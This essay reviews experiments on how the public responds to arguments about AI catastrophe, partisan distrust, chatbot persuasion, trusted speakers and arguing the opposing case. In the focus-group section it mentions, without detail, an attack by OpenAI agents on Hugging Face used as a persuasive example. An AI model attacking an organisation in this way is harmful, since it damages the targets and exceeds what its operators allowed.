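Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe throughout.

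A quarter of a point is a reasonable effect for five headlines, but the evidence was weaker when the researchers used a ten-point scale. The question also mixed how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with whether it could cause one. The article doesn't report results by party or ideology, but another researcher could probably calculate them, since the samples were balanced for ideology and the data are public.

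No published randomised trial appears to have compared how Democrats and Republicans respond to arguments about AI catastrophe. The closest evidence is from focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and the story made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had dismissed it as scaremongering.

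This suggests that conservatives' doubts were partly about the speakers, and that an actual event can overcome those doubts. But Engagious gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script. In the second round, for example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid. A proper trial would randomly assign conservatives to hear about either the chief executives' warnings or the incident, and keep the rest of the script the same.

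The case against intervention has had even less testing. Engagious tried an opposition script that promised gains in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of the claims. The script was about c, the benefits people would forgo, rather than about officials abusing their powers. In the April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others. The survey described that drawback in only half a sentence, so it did not test the best argument about it. One listener in the liberal focus groups raised the missing question of officials' power unprompted, asking "Who's regulating the regulators?"

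Researchers could fill the gap by randomly assigning people to hear a talk on AI catastrophe, an equally good talk on the abuse of emergency powers, or a talk on something unrelated, and then asking everyone to estimate both p and q. If the first talk lowered q or the second lowered p, that talk would have changed a belief without offering evidence about it.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to avoid messages like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the public to demand regulation, and argue that talk of extinction makes people defensive because it reminds them of death. In their view, campaigners should start with harms people can picture, such as lost jobs or a child's attachment to a chatbot, and then press for measures that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety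 tests and independent audits.

Their evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each round, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last. The order varied somewhat by group, with messages about weapons of mass destruction appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

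The advice goes further than the survey supports. The survey ranked messages against one another, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect, and it did not measure anyone's estimate of p before or after. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. Both results can be correct, because a person may believe a warning and still find a message about their job a better reason to write to a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, so wording mattered, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their psychological explanation on AI, and that a campaign about everyday harms might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

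The advice can also make people's beliefs less accurate. It recommends vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", relying on people's habit of judging how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. An opponent of regulation could do the same with one shocking story about a regulator. Someone who comes to want an AI agency because of concern about jobs may also raise their estimate of p through solution attraction, without hearing any argument about catastrophe.

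### A chatbot with a side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much a chatbot's apparent politics affects its ability to persuade. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief they held that went against the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the consensus.

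Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that leaned towards the other party. In the strongest version, Democrats also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% of participants completely reversed their view. With the strongest warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect, and 22% completely reversed their view. The warning's effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

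Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than a loss of interest. It also fits ordinary caution, since anyone who learns that a salesman is on commission has reason to ask more questions. Either way, most of the persuasive effect remained. The result suggests that calling a source on AI risk partisan would make its arguments less persuasive but not useless. However, the topic was economics, and a chatbot that discusses the dangers of AI has an additional conflict of interest.

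Other experiments suggest that people object to a machine's motives more than to its being a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages on four policies, including geoengineering, and found that they were just as persuasive when readers were told AI had written them. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation helped people resist. Short experiments may also exaggerate how much AI changes opinions in everyday life. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little effect.

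### Changing the remedy, or hearing it later

Kafka and Campbell's advice to offer more than one remedy follows naturally from solution aversion. But each participant in the climate and geoengineering experiments heard about at most one remedy, and nobody seems to have tested presenting several together. A listener who hears about both a licence and private insurance might relax because one of them is acceptable, or might focus on the one they hate.

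In focus groups, Engagious presented six measures, including incident reports, a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred these to the general idea of "more regulation". They also supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a well-chosen set of options may win support for a policy without changing p. Such support can be reasonable if the measures are cheap and useful for other reasons.

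A second proposal is to judge the problem before hearing the remedy. A committee could have its members write down p before anyone proposes a licence or a treaty. The geoengineering study gives this some indirect support, since Americans were more divided over the climate evidence when they had read about emission limits beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal directly. It might not help much with a familiar danger, since Republicans in the inequality studies reacted to policies they only presumed would follow.

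The same rule needs a change to work for intervention risk. People can estimate p before they know the remedy, but q is the chance of tyranny that a particular remedy adds, so they have to know the remedy to estimate it. They could instead judge the remedy's powers before learning its purpose. The committee would read that an agency may inspect private computers and shut down companies, and estimate how likely officials are to abuse these powers, without knowing whether the target is AI, money laundering or illegal weapons. A member who changed their answer sharply on learning the target would have to explain why officials are more trustworthy when pursuing one goal than another. There may be a good explanation, such as stricter courts in one field.

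### Speakers from the listener's own side

This proposal has been tested much more, though mostly on climate change and vaccines. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of experiments, reports that evangelical students believed more in climate change after a lecture by an evangelical climate scientist. Messages from the military raised conservatives' concern about climate change but did not make conservatives in general more willing to support policies against it. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that an online campaign with speakers chosen to appeal to Republicans raised agreement with several beliefs about global warming by a few percentage points.

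The effects on support for a remedy are similarly small. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Republicans who heard from a Republican instead of a Democrat rated their trust in the speaker 1.03 points higher out of 10, but their support for reflecting sunlight away from the earth was only 0.37 points higher. Democrats responded in much the same way to a Democrat. Because the comparison was with a speaker from the other party, it is unclear whether hearing from their own party raised people's ratings or hearing from the other party lowered them.

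Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured behaviour instead of opinion. In October 2021 they spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump recommending Covid vaccines. They estimate that the video led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county where it was shown, or about 104,000 in total. If that is right, each extra vaccination cost only about a dollar, which is cheap. But if the video had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least that favourable about one time in ten.

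A speaker who persuades people on one side can put off people on the other. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 responses. In October 2020, telling people that Trump endorsed a future Covid vaccine made strong Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing, and lowered willingness by 9 points overall. The following spring, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama put off people who were still unvaccinated, including Democrats. Plain information did not always have an effect, but when it did, it worked better than endorsements. Facts about an expected winter surge and a new booster raised people's intention to get the booster by about 8 points, with similar increases in every party.

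That last result is the most encouraging for informing the public about AI, because it suggests that people of different parties can learn from the same facts. But it concerned a remedy for a disease they had lived with for two years. People have no such experience of catastrophic AI, so trust in the speaker may matter more. The right person to explain the Hugging Face incident to conservatives might then be a Republican general, and a civil liberties lawyer might be right for explaining to liberals how a licensing agency could go wrong. But a trusted speaker also makes false claims more believable, so choosing speakers this way improves people's beliefs only if the speaker is right.

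### Arguing the other side's case

The remaining proposal is to have people state the strongest case for the danger they discount. Psychologists call a simple version "consider the opposite". *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that this technique has reduced overconfidence and confirmation bias in laboratory studies, mostly with students.

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with 203 people, many of them students. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against their real position on issues such as abortion, and rewarded those who both argued better than their opponent and passed as sincere. People who argued the opposite case moved towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations when they only wrote and 0.51 when they debated someone.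 The shift was smaller but still present two to six weeks later. Only about 25 people wrote for the opposite side, and the writing sessions took place after the debates, so the two figures don't fairly compare writing with debating.

A larger experiment found the reverse. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had most of their 527 American participants argue with a chatbot. Those who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who argued against their own. This may be because the chatbot always argued the opposite side from the participant, so people who defended their own view heard a capable case against it, while people who played devil's advocate heard a capable case for what they already believed. Someone who wants to understand a danger they discount should therefore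 hear the argument from a person who believes it, and be careful about having an ally rebut it straight away.

Learning the facts on both sides of an issue may be enough to shift people's views. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) found that people were willing to learn facts for and against their own policy positions, and that doing so made their attitudes more moderate. The effect was still visible a month later.

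Understanding opponents may improve the tone of a debate, though the adversarial collaboration showed that it does not guarantee agreement. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked people in Britain to give reasons for both sides on veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Participants passed if their opponents agreed with the reasons they wrote for the opposing side as much as with reasons written by people who held that view. Those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. But this was a correlation, and it may arise because people who already respect their opponents listen to them more.

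A more serious difficulty is that arguing for a position can create a bias as well as correct one, so a person who starts with the right estimate could end up with a wrong one. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. Hearing the other team for an hour did not remove the effect, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

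Moving to the middle isn't neutral about policy either. Suppose Anna and Ben each argue the other's case and meet halfway, with both now putting p and q at 6%. By their new estimates, the measure prevents 24 units of harm and causes 34, so both oppose it. Only Anna has changed her verdict, although they moved equally far. If her original figures were correct, both are now wrong to oppose the measure.

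Researchers should therefore check whether the exercise makes people more accurate as well as more moderate. They could ask participants questions with known answers, like those in the AI version of Thaler's test, have them argue for the danger they discount, and then ask the questions again. A control group would spend the same time arguing about something else. If people on both sides ended up closer to the true numbers than the control group did, the exercise would have reduced their errors. If they moved towards whatever they had argued for, whether or not it was true, the exercise would only have replaced one bias with another.
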